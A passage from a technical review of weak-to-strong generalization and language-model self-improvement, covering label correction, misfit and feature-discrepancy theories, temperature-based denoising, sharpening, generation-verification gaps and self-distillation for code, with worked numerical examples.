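3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

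Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The corrected probability that A is better is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the method favors A despite the teacher's choice. This resembles the corrections for known error rates, except that the error rates vary with the input and the method also uses the strong model's prediction.

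The second method, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the fact that the better response stays the same when the two responses are swapped. It searches the strong model's internal activations for a signal that follows this rule, and gives more weight to examples where the signal agrees with the teacher. After a short round of fine-tuning, it adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and stay consistent when the order changes. Unlike rephrasing a question, swapping the responses can't change which one is better. This may be why requiring consistency helped here.

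Wen and colleagues then tried the first method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with data about which chat responses are more helpful. The score improved by half a point, within the noise. The untrained model had only a slight preference between most pairs of responses, which is rarely enough for the method to overturn the teacher's label. If the strong model gives A a 52% chance instead of 80%, the same calculation yields 42% for A, and the teacher's label stands. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they asked only for a one-word choice and didn't let it reason first.

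### Written solutions and longer tasks

Most of these experiments use tasks with two possible labels. Chess is an exception, but each answer is still only a single move. More recent studies have tested longer outputs.

In *Trust Functions*, Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and larger models then learned from them through reinforcement learning. The teacher answered 4.3% of the test problems correctly, and Qwen3-4B answered 10.9% correctly before training. Training raised the 4B model's score to 19.6% with unfiltered solutions and 22.0% with filtered ones, close to the 22.9% it reached with true answers. About 69% of the filtered training answers were right, so the training data was much more accurate than the teacher's answers on the test.

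*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) applied the idea to interactive tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions in a simulated environment. Strong models trained on a weak model's recorded attempts consistently outperformed the weak model, though only modestly with standard training methods. The best results came from arranging the attempts as a tree and searching it for the most successful combinations of steps. This gain came partly from better data, because the search gave the strong model better examples than the weak model's raw behaviour.

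*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) likewise tries to improve the data before the student is trained on it. It reports that noise and bias in a weak model's answers limit what a strong model can learn from them. The method compares the weak model's word probabilities before and after alignment training and favours the words that this training made more likely. Students trained on the resulting samples performed better across several model families.

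Gains were much less reliable when models supplied their own rewards for written reasoning. Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for matching their own majority answer, and only Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters initially got better at science questions but collapsed after about 500 steps. Rewarding the models for certainty instead led to collapse in every case. The failing models often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them. A Llama model benefited from majority rewards after fine-tuning on full worked solutions, but not after fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions.

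### When the student fails to improve

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely on misleading cues. One of its four image collections shows water birds and land birds. In 95% of the original training photographs, the background matches the type of bird, so a teacher can do well by looking at the background, but it then makes mistakes on the other 5%, such as a duck in a forest.

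When the teacher had learned from balanced photographs, students gained more if their own unlabelled photographs were balanced too. But when it had learned from the biased collection, students gained less as their photographs became more balanced, even though balanced data normally reduces bias. A likely reason is that a balanced set contains many more ducks in forests, and the teacher mislabels them all in the same way. In a simplified linear model, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the teacher's and the student's share of unusual examples. If that difference is large enough, even unlimited pseudolabels can leave the student no better than its teacher.

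As a remedy, the researchers retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels better. This gave higher average accuracy than ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was biased and the photographs were balanced, the method worked partly by discarding many of the unusual examples, along with the teacher's wrong labels for them.

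A student also gains less if it already makes the same mistakes as its teacher. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. For each pair and task, they measured how similar the two models' mistakes were before training, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. Students gained much less where the mistakes were similar (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student, but the correlation was still clear after controlling for these, at −0.35. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how good a teacher is. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with linear students in which two teachers have the same average error, but one leaves the student with twice as much error as the other does.

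In experiments by Goel and colleagues, student models started at an average accuracy of 75.1% and reached 82.5% after learning from teachers that scored 79.2%. The same strong models scored 86.3% when trained on true labels. To find the source of the students' gain, the researchers examined questions on which the teacher and the model trained on true labels disagreed. When only the teacher was wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which must reflect its own knowledge. When only the teacher was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned some things from the teacher that training on true labels had not brought out.

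The researchers then compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If this continues, models will learn less from one another. A model that labels its own training data is the limiting case, because teacher and student start with exactly the same mistakes. *Trust Functions* shows that such a model can still improve, but it can't get facts from its teacher that it doesn't already have.

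## Why a stronger student can exceed a weaker teacher

A student may outperform its teacher because it can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into an inequality. Their theory covers regression, where a model predicts a number, and it measures error by the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and its teacher. Under suitable conditions,

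student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the student still disagrees with its teacher after training, it has improved by at least the amount of that disagreement.

### Misfit

The theory requires that the set of functions the student could learn include the true function and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. A linear model's functions form a convex set, because averaging two weighted sums of features gives another weighted sum. The theory therefore suits students that keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer. It also assumes that training finds the function in the set closest to the teacher.

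The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the functions' answers. Training picks the point S in the student's set that is closest to the teacher. The set is convex and contains the truth, so it also contains the whole line from S to the truth. If the angle at S between the teacher and the truth were less than 90°, a small step from S towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. S is already the closest point, so the angle must be at least 90°. In such a triangle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The longest side squared is the teacher's error, and the other two squares are the misfit and the student's error, so the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. If the set contains every linear function of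 the features, Pythagoras' theorem applies and the gain equals the misfit exactly.

Suppose a student's features can't distinguish two equally common paraphrases of a film review, so the student has to give both the same score. The table shows three cases.

| Case | True scores | Teacher's scores | Student's scores | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's mistakes differ | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
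| The teacher repeats a mistake | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The student can't represent the truth | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A student that must give paraphrases the same score can only average the teacher's scores for them. Averaging removes most of the error when the teacher's mistakes differ from one paraphrase to the next, but the student copies in full any mistake the teacher repeats. If the paraphrases deserve different scores, the teacher was right to separate them, and the difference between the student's scores and the teacher's measures how much accuracy the student has lost.

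Disagreement is therefore a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations by having the better model teach the worse one. The disagreement between them then matched how much less accurate the student was than its teacher. The better model isn't always the larger one. When they pretrained both models on little data, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one.

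A student that can represent its teacher exactly has no misfit after perfect training, so the inequality does not guarantee any gain. This agrees with the experiment by Burns and colleagues in which students hardly improved on teachers they could reproduce exactly. Limiting the student's ability to copy the teacher can restore the guarantee. For example, linear functions whose squared weights sum to at most a fixed amount also form a convex set. If the true function is in this set and the teacher is outside it, a student restricted to the set must improve on the teacher.

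Charikar and colleagues also tested the inequality on three collections of molecules, where the models predicted properties such as solubility. The student was a standard-sized pretrained network, and its teachers were much smaller networks with little pretraining. For one collection, they ranked eight teachers by their error minus the misfit, and the teacher with the lowest value produced the best student. But that value was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07, so the gain was smaller than the misfit. Their more general theorem allows for this by adding terms for limited data and for a truth that the student can only approximate. The data term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples. Ranking teachers this way also requires some true labels to compute each teacher's error.

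Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the analysis to other losses in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, according to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025). These include the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, weighted by the student's probabilities. Ordinary cross-entropy training uses the teacher's probabilities as weights instead.

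### Discrepancy between features

Students also outperform their teachers on easy tasks, where the teacher can represent the truth well enough. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes these gains to noise in the teacher's own training labels. A different random sample of labels would produce a slightly different teacher, and the part of the squared error that comes from this randomness is called variance.

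In their model, the teacher and the student are linear models on separate sets of pretrained features. The teacher uses *d*ₜ independent features and learns from *n* noisy labels, which gives it a variance proportional to *d*ₜ/*n*. The student uses *d*ₛ features and learns from *N* pseudolabels. If the two models have *k* features in common, the student's variance is proportional to

*k*/*n* + (*d*ₛ/*N*) × (*d*ₜ − *k*)/*n*.

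The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the features they share. The variance in the teacher's other features is multiplied by *d*ₛ/*N*. The table shows the result for a student trained on 2,000 pseudolabels from a teacher with 100 features, 1,000 labels and a variance of 0.100.

| Student's features | Features shared with the teacher | Student's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.011 |
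| 20 | 20 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.100 |

A student can gain by using fewer features than its teacher, even if the teacher has all of the student's features, or by using different ones. A student with the same features as its teacher gains nothing. More pseudolabels reduce only the variance in features that the student lacks, so the student with 10 shared features cannot get below 0.010.

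Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's brand. The teacher classifies the car by its shape, which takes many features, while the student uses the logo, which takes few. If the teacher has learned a wrong rule about headlights, its mistakes are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like random label noise when the student trains on them, as in co-training.

The formula assumes that both sets of features are nearly sufficient for the task. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by a feature the teacher lacks altogether, or mistakes that people repeat in the original labels. It fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that students gain less from teachers whose mistakes resemble their own.

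### Larger students and a limit on the gain

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a larger student can outperform its teacher even without pretraining. Both are two-layer networks in which the first layer computes fixed random features and training adjusts only the second. The teacher has few features but unlimited true labels, so its errors come only from its small size. The student has many more features and learns only from the teacher's labels. With enough training it would copy the teacher, but it first learns the directions along which its features vary most. If training stops at the right time, the student has learned most of the true function and little of the teacher's error.

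Medvedev and colleagues also proved that a poor teacher can't produce a nearly perfect student in this way. The limit applies to any choice of features, including pretrained ones, and to many training methods.

Geometry shows where such a limit comes from. Scale the errors so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, and let *L* be the teacher's error. If the teacher makes the best possible use of its features, its predictions are at a right angle to its errors, and their average square is 1 − *L*. Suppose the student starts at zero and keeps a share between 0 and 1 of the teacher's output in each direction. It then ends up inside or on a sphere whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The truth lies outside this sphere, so the student's error is at least the squared distance between them:

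(√(1 + 3*L*) − √(1 − *L*))² / 4.

For a good teacher, this is close to *L*².

| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 65% |

A weaker limit applies to chains in which each student teaches the next. Neither limit applies when a student's fine-tuning starts from a useful pretrained function instead of zero. The sphere then extends from that function to the teacher, and the true function may lie inside it.

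In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) worked out when a very wide student can reach an error of about *L*². They split the truth into components of increasing complexity, numbered by degree. If the inputs have *d* dimensions, a teacher with *d*³ random features can learn a component of degree 2 but not one of degree 4. The student learns low degrees first, and each further degree takes about *d* times as long. The table shows how the errors shrink as *d* grows, ignoring constant factors.

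| Truth | Teacher's features | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2, training stops in time | *d*³ | 1/*d* | 1/*d*² |
| Degree 2, training goes on too long | *d*³ | 1/*d* | 1/*d* |
| Degree 2 plus a small part of degree 4 | *d*³ | 1/*d* | 1/*d* at best |
| Degree 2 plus a much smaller part of degree 4 | *d*⁵ | 1/*d*³ | 1/*d*⁵ at best |

With 100 dimensions and a true function of degree 2, the teacher's error would be around 1%, and the error of a student that stops training at the right time would be around 0.01%. A student that stops before learning the degree-2 components is much worse than its teacher, and one that trains until it learns components near the limit of the teacher's ability copies the teacher's errors.

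When the target function has a part that the teacher can't represent, no choice of when to stop training reduces the student's error by more than a constant factor, because the labels contain almost no information about that part. A teacher with *d*⁵ features can represent both parts, but by the time the student has learned the target's small degree-4 part, it has also copied some of the teacher's degree-4 errors. The best possible error is therefore 1/*d*⁵, instead of the 1/*d*⁶ that squaring the teacher's error would give.

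These results depend on an unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Oliveira and Paquette found that their formulas closely matched simulations.

### Learning a harder cue

Oh and colleagues studied a student that, unlike a random feature network, learns new features. Each input in their model contains two cues and some noise. As in the account by Shin and colleagues, the cues can be both easy, both hard or one of each, and the student learns the hard cue from the mixed inputs, which the teacher labels correctly. The hard cue can appear with either a plus or a minus sign without changing the class. The teacher is linear, so what it learns from one sign cancels what it learns from the other, and it can only guess when both cues are hard. The student is a two-layer network that can use different units for each sign.

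Oh and colleagues proved that with plenty of pseudolabels, the student passes through a stage where it answers every training input correctly, including those with wrong labels. At that stage, it is also almost perfect on new inputs.

In their simulations, further training undid this gain, although they haven't proved that it must. Their explanation resembles the one for memorisation in image networks: the wrong labels on inputs with only hard cues come to dominate, and the student unlearns the hard cue.

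The simulated teacher scored 85.1%, close to the best possible for a linear model, since 30% of the inputs had only hard cues. The students' results depended on the number of pseudolabels:

- With 75 pseudolabels, the student memorised them all and did about as well as its teacher.
- With 2,000, it also fitted every label but still outperformed the teacher, because there were enough mixed inputs to learn from.
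- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on and then got worse.

Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern on altered MNIST images. They placed two digits side by side, made the digits 4 to 9 almost invisible and surrounded the digits with noise. The models had to tell even digits from odd ones. With 500 pseudolabels, the student scored 1.4 points less than its teacher. With 1,000 it scored 2.4 points more, but with 2,500 the gain fell to 0.7 points. These are averages over five runs that varied by up to 4 points, so the decline may be due to chance.

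### Pretraining as a starting point

Pretraining can determine whether a student learns anything from its teacher. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which the answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. The chosen relationship has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts far from the right direction gets almost no guidance.

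In *d* dimensions, a random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the right one, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to *d*, the student stays near its starting point even with true labels, so it does worse than a teacher whose direction is roughly right.

Yao and colleagues model pretraining as a search for the direction in which unlabelled data vary the most. If this direction is close enough to the right one, the student starts in a region where the pull towards the truth outweighs the teacher's errors. They prove that the student then stays in this region, though the teacher's errors limit how close it can get to the truth. The guaranteed region is small, between 0.6° and 6.1° around the right direction in the examples they calculated, but in simulations it extended to about 50°. The theorem bounds only the student's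 distance from the truth, so it guarantees that the student outperforms the teacher only if the teacher is further from the truth than this bound.

In one simulation, a student whose starting direction had a correlation of 0.1 with the correct direction never outperformed its teacher. Students that started at 0.7 or more quickly outperformed their teacher, but lost some of the gain when training continued.

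Yao and colleagues also tested language models saved at different stages of pretraining, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. The teachers were models from the same families with about a billion parameters, and the task was to judge which responses were more helpful or more harmless. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each student. Early versions did poorly, and the first 15 Pythia versions essentially failed to outperform their teacher. Later versions improved and then levelled off.

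Students did better when a linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from the pretrained model's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. The experiment shows that these students needed pretraining, but it can't confirm the proposed mechanism, because pretraining improves a model in many ways.

The results are consistent with the gains that Medvedev and colleagues found without pretraining. Their networks can learn the simpler parts of a task starting from zero, but Yao and colleagues chose a task with no simpler parts that a network can learn this way.

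### Teachers that are close to guessing

Good features can also compensate for very poor labels. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, the teacher is a linear classifier whose accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student is also linear and could represent the teacher exactly, but its accuracy approaches 100% if it gets enough pseudolabels and otherwise stays close to chance.

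The teacher's rule contains a faint trace of the truth among many small errors. The student's features give more weight to the true direction, so with enough labels the trace grows faster than the errors. Write the student's output as λ × true signal + noise, where the signal and the noise vary equally. Its accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π,

which is 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. For some settings, the student would have failed if it had trained on the teacher's few true labels instead, so many almost random labels can be worth more than a few correct ones.

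This result is consistent with the limit on what a poor teacher can achieve, because that limit concerns squared error, and a student can have a large squared error and still classify correctly. For example, if a student's output is always 1% of the right value, its squared error is 98% of that of a model that always outputs zero, but its output always has the right sign, so it picks the right class.

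The student's advantage comes entirely from its features. If the teacher has the same features, the student becomes accurate only when the teacher already is, so a model can't improve itself this way.

### How the theories compare

The theories differ in the advantage they attribute to the student and in what they predict when the same model is both teacher and student. The table includes expansion and repeated shrinkage, which don't require a stronger student.

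| Account | What gives the student its advantage | If teacher and student are the same model | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | It can represent the truth but not all of the teacher's errors | No misfit, so no guaranteed gain | Some text datasets, besides molecules |
| Discrepancy (Dong and colleagues) | It uses fewer or different features | It inherits all the variance, so no gain | Some language tasks, besides images |
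| Size and early stopping (Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette) | It has more features and stops before copying the errors | No gain if the teacher already makes the best use of its features | None reported; proofs and simulations |
| Harder cues (Oh and colleagues) | It can learn a cue that the teacher can't | A linear student must still guess on inputs with only hard cues | None reported; artificial data and altered digits |
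| Pretraining (Yao and colleagues) | It starts close to the truth | No change if the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher | Response ratings, with 471 saved versions of two models |
| Near-random labels (*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*) | Its features emphasise the true direction | No gain | None reported; proofs and simulations |
| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | It treats similar inputs alike | A gain is possible if training makes the model more consistent | Film reviews with labels from a word rule |
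| Repeated shrinkage (Mobahi and colleagues) | A penalty removes more noise than signal | A gain is possible if the errors lie in weak directions | None reported; photographs |

The predictions in the third column compare the student with its teacher, not with the model before training, so they are compatible with the gains that *Trust Functions* found when pretrained models learned from their own labels. They don't cover a teacher that revises its answers before the student trains on them.

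## From class labels to generated text

Most of these theories concern students that pick a class or predict a number. A language model writes text, and many different texts can be acceptable answers to the same question. The model also usually samples its answer instead of giving the most probable one, so its accuracy depends on how it samples as well as on what it has learned.

Fine-tuning on written answers sums the cross-entropy loss over the tokens of each answer. A perfect student learns its teacher's whole distribution of answers, including how often the teacher is wrong, just as it would with sampled class labels. A classifier, however, normally outputs only the most probable class, the mode of the distribution it learned.

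### Temperature

Developers control the sampling with a number called the temperature, *T*. The model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely answers, and as *T* approaches 0, the probability of the most likely one approaches 1.

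Suppose a question has two possible answers and 70% of the training answers are right. At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities, so the right answer gets 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The table also shows the case where only 30% are right.

| Training answers that are right | Student at temperature 1 | Student at temperature 0.5 | Student that always gives the likelier answer |
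|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature therefore has the same effect as a majority vote, which amplifies whichever answer is more common.

When there are more than two possible texts, the most common one (the mode) can be wrong even if most answers are right, because the right answers may be split over many wordings.

| Training answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest text |
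|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, in ten equally common wordings; 30% wrong, all worded alike | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| 30% right, all worded alike; 70% wrong, in ten equally common versions | 30% | 65% | 100% |

In mathematics, voting on final answers avoids the problem in the first row, because differently worded solutions that end in the same number count as votes for the same answer. Majority-vote training relies on this. An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer to extract, so a developer would need another way to decide which texts mean the same thing.

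### Imitating many experts

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model that imitates a group of experts can outperform the best of them. They assumed that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator's distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions. At temperature 1, its score is the average of their scores, so the imitator can't beat the best expert, however much data it has.

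A model trained to imitate experts can outperform them when it samples at a low temperature. Suppose there are two experts and ten possible answers to every question. Each expert knows a different half of the topics perfectly and guesses on the rest, so each is right 55% of the time. At temperature 1, the imitator gives the right answer to every question a probability of 55% and each wrong answer 5%, so it is also right 55% of the time. But its most probable answer is always right, and lowering the temperature makes it choose that answer more often. The same argument applies to a single expert who makes random mistakes.

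To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next move in written records of online chess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating close to 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, which suggests that the lower temperature mainly prevented occasional blunders.

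The third model didn't outperform the best players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. In common positions, the moves in the higher-rated collections were less varied, so voting could correct less. Three collections are too few to confirm this explanation. The researchers also stress that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and gives no evidence of ideas that a human expert couldn't have had.

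Denoising alone is a weak reason to train a model on its own answers, because the model is the only expert and a developer can lower its sampling temperature without any training.

### The objection that self-training adds no information

Training a model on its own outputs also faces a more basic objection. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a model's outputs can't create information that the model didn't already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this but reply that models may be limited by computation rather than information. A model may contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to use, and training can reduce the amount needed.

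A language model can easily compute the probability of a given text. Finding its most probable text is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. If the most probable texts tend to be good ones, the model contains useful knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely reveals.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses that the model itself scores highly. This score, called the self-reward, could be a grade that the model writes, but their theorems use the logarithm of the response's probability. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ.

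One way to sharpen a model is to fine-tune it on the best of *N* responses:

1. Sample *N* responses to each question from the original model.
2. Compute the self-reward of each response and keep the one with the highest.
3. Fine-tune the model on the responses that remain.

The student learns to produce in one attempt what the teacher needed *N* attempts to find, which is an example of amortisation. Nothing in the method would make the student outperform the full best-of-*N* procedure.

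### Coverage

Sharpening by sampling can work only if the most probable response turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the most probable response).

If that probability is 5% on every question, C is 20, and 50 samples miss the response about 8% of the time. If it is 50% on half of the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501, and 50 samples miss the response 95% of the time on the harder half. The researchers proved that best-of-*N* fine-tuning succeeds if the student can represent the best-of-*N* distribution, there are enough questions, and *N* is large enough compared with C/ε. They also proved that, for any method that can only sample responses and compute their probabilities, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to C in the worst case.

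This condition is hard to meet for long texts. If every token of the most probable 200-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.0035%, and C is about 28,000. A relaxed version of the theorem accepts responses nearly as probable as the best one, which makes the condition much easier to meet. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof requires additional structure in the model.

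Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, is sure to find the most probable text if that text has a probability above 1/2, so the model doesn't have to be perfectly sharpened to be useful. Below 1/2, greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, and starts with "B" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a text with probability 20%, although the text that starts with "B" has probability 40%.

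### Sharpening in practice

Huang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and one specialised model on a number puzzle. They sampled up to 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. This was more accurate than a single sample at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task, and more accurate than greedy decoding for many combinations but not all. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Right responses tended to be more probable than wrong ones, as the method requires.

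Self-reward sometimes failed because weak models gave higher probabilities to poor responses. Short responses are also more probable than long ones, because their probability is a product of fewer terms. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got worse with more samples because the method selected short answers that skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length, or voting on final answers, generally worked better.

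The training experiment used four combinations of model and task in which the selection had worked well. The students were fine-tuned on the most probable of 50 responses. When sampled at temperature 1, they were more accurate than the original models with greedy decoding. The relative gains were 19%, 12% and 2% for Phi3.5-Mini on three tasks and 9% for Mistral-7B on competition mathematics. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic. They still show that a model can learn to give in one attempt some of the answers it previously found only by selecting from many responses.

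The theorems guarantee only that the student finds the most likely text. If that text is wrong, sharpening makes the model worse, as in the temperature example where 30% of the answers are right.

### The generation-verification gap

The usefulness of a self-reward therefore depends on how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

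gap = accuracy of the answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them − accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. When it checks its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.16), or 77%, are right, so the gap between that and its original accuracy is 17 points. If it accepted the same share of right and wrong answers, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about which answers are right. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest possible gain, here 40 points, to give about 0.43.

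They list three conditions for self-improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, filtering them with the model's own checks must favour the better ones, and the student must closely reproduce the distribution of the filtered answers. The gain from training is then at least the difference in average quality between the filtered answers and all the model's answers, minus the student's error in reproducing the filtered distribution.

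Their experiments used 128 answers per question from models of several families. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no positive gap, though they could solve some of the problems. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Two other tasks gave different results:

| Task, Qwen-2 models | Accuracy before checking | Gap |
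|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 14% to 41% | Less than 1 point |
| Small sudoku puzzles, up to 7 billion parameters | 2% or less | About 0 |
| Small sudoku puzzles, 72 billion parameters | 9% | 17 points |

Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models had the skill to check one. For factual questions, Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds little.

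The gains from repeating the procedure shrank quickly. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds for models of every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, so training had removed some rare right answers. Two of the students also outperformed the filtered answers they learned from, because fine-tuning had taught them to put the final answer in the required format. Their higher scores are therefore little evidence of better mathematics.

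### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a substantial gap between recognising and recalling facts at certain stages of learning. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested the two abilities separately. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced an answer, the models gave the new one but still accepted the old one as correct.

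Large commercial models showed a similar gap between recalling real facts and checking them. Asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. The gap mostly disappeared for recent events with a lot of coverage, and the model could neither recall nor check old lottery numbers. More reasoning effort made little difference to recall or to overall accuracy in checking.

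Only one of the two studies found a large gap, possibly because Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates. If GPT 5.4 could reject its own wrong scores as reliably as the altered ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But a model's own mistakes are by definition answers it finds plausible, so they are probably harder to reject. The coverage problem also remains, because a model can't select a fact that it recognises but never produces.

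Filtering helps when the checks are informative. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models write several solutions to each problem and judge each one in three ways, with up to five judgements of each kind. A solution entered the training data only if every judgement was favourable. With eight solutions per problem and the strictest checks, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.0 and 6.7 points on two mathematics competitions. It also improved in science and programming, whereas training on unfiltered solutions made it worse at programming than it had been before training.

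### Simple self-distillation

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, got large gains in programming without any such filter. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed empty and one-line responses, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's single-attempt accuracy rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. Five other models improved by 2 to 8 points. The researchers also used this test to compare settings, which may have inflated the results, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct still gained 8.5 points on an older set of problems.

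A model trained on its own unaltered samples would have nothing to learn on average, so the method depends on the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues at Apple changed the temperature and used truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-*k* truncation keeps the *k* most likely tokens, while top-*p* truncation keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

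They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token makes sense, such as the name of a variable the program must use next, but many wrong tokens each have a small probability. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable, for instance when the program could use either a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but reduces variety at forks, while a high temperature does the opposite.

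*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) separates locks from forks by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when all the leading candidates are equally likely. Positions at or below 0.20 count as locks, and those at or above 0.60 count as forks.

The training samples can affect locks and forks differently, as in this example. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90%, and 100 wrong tokens have 0.1% each. At a fork, three good options have 40%, 20% and 10%, and 300 bad ones have 0.1% each. The last column uses a temperature of 2, top-*k* with *k* = 3, and top-*p* with *p* = 0.8.

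| Position | Original model, temperature 1 | Original model, temperature 0.5 | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: right token | 90% | Almost 100% | 100% |
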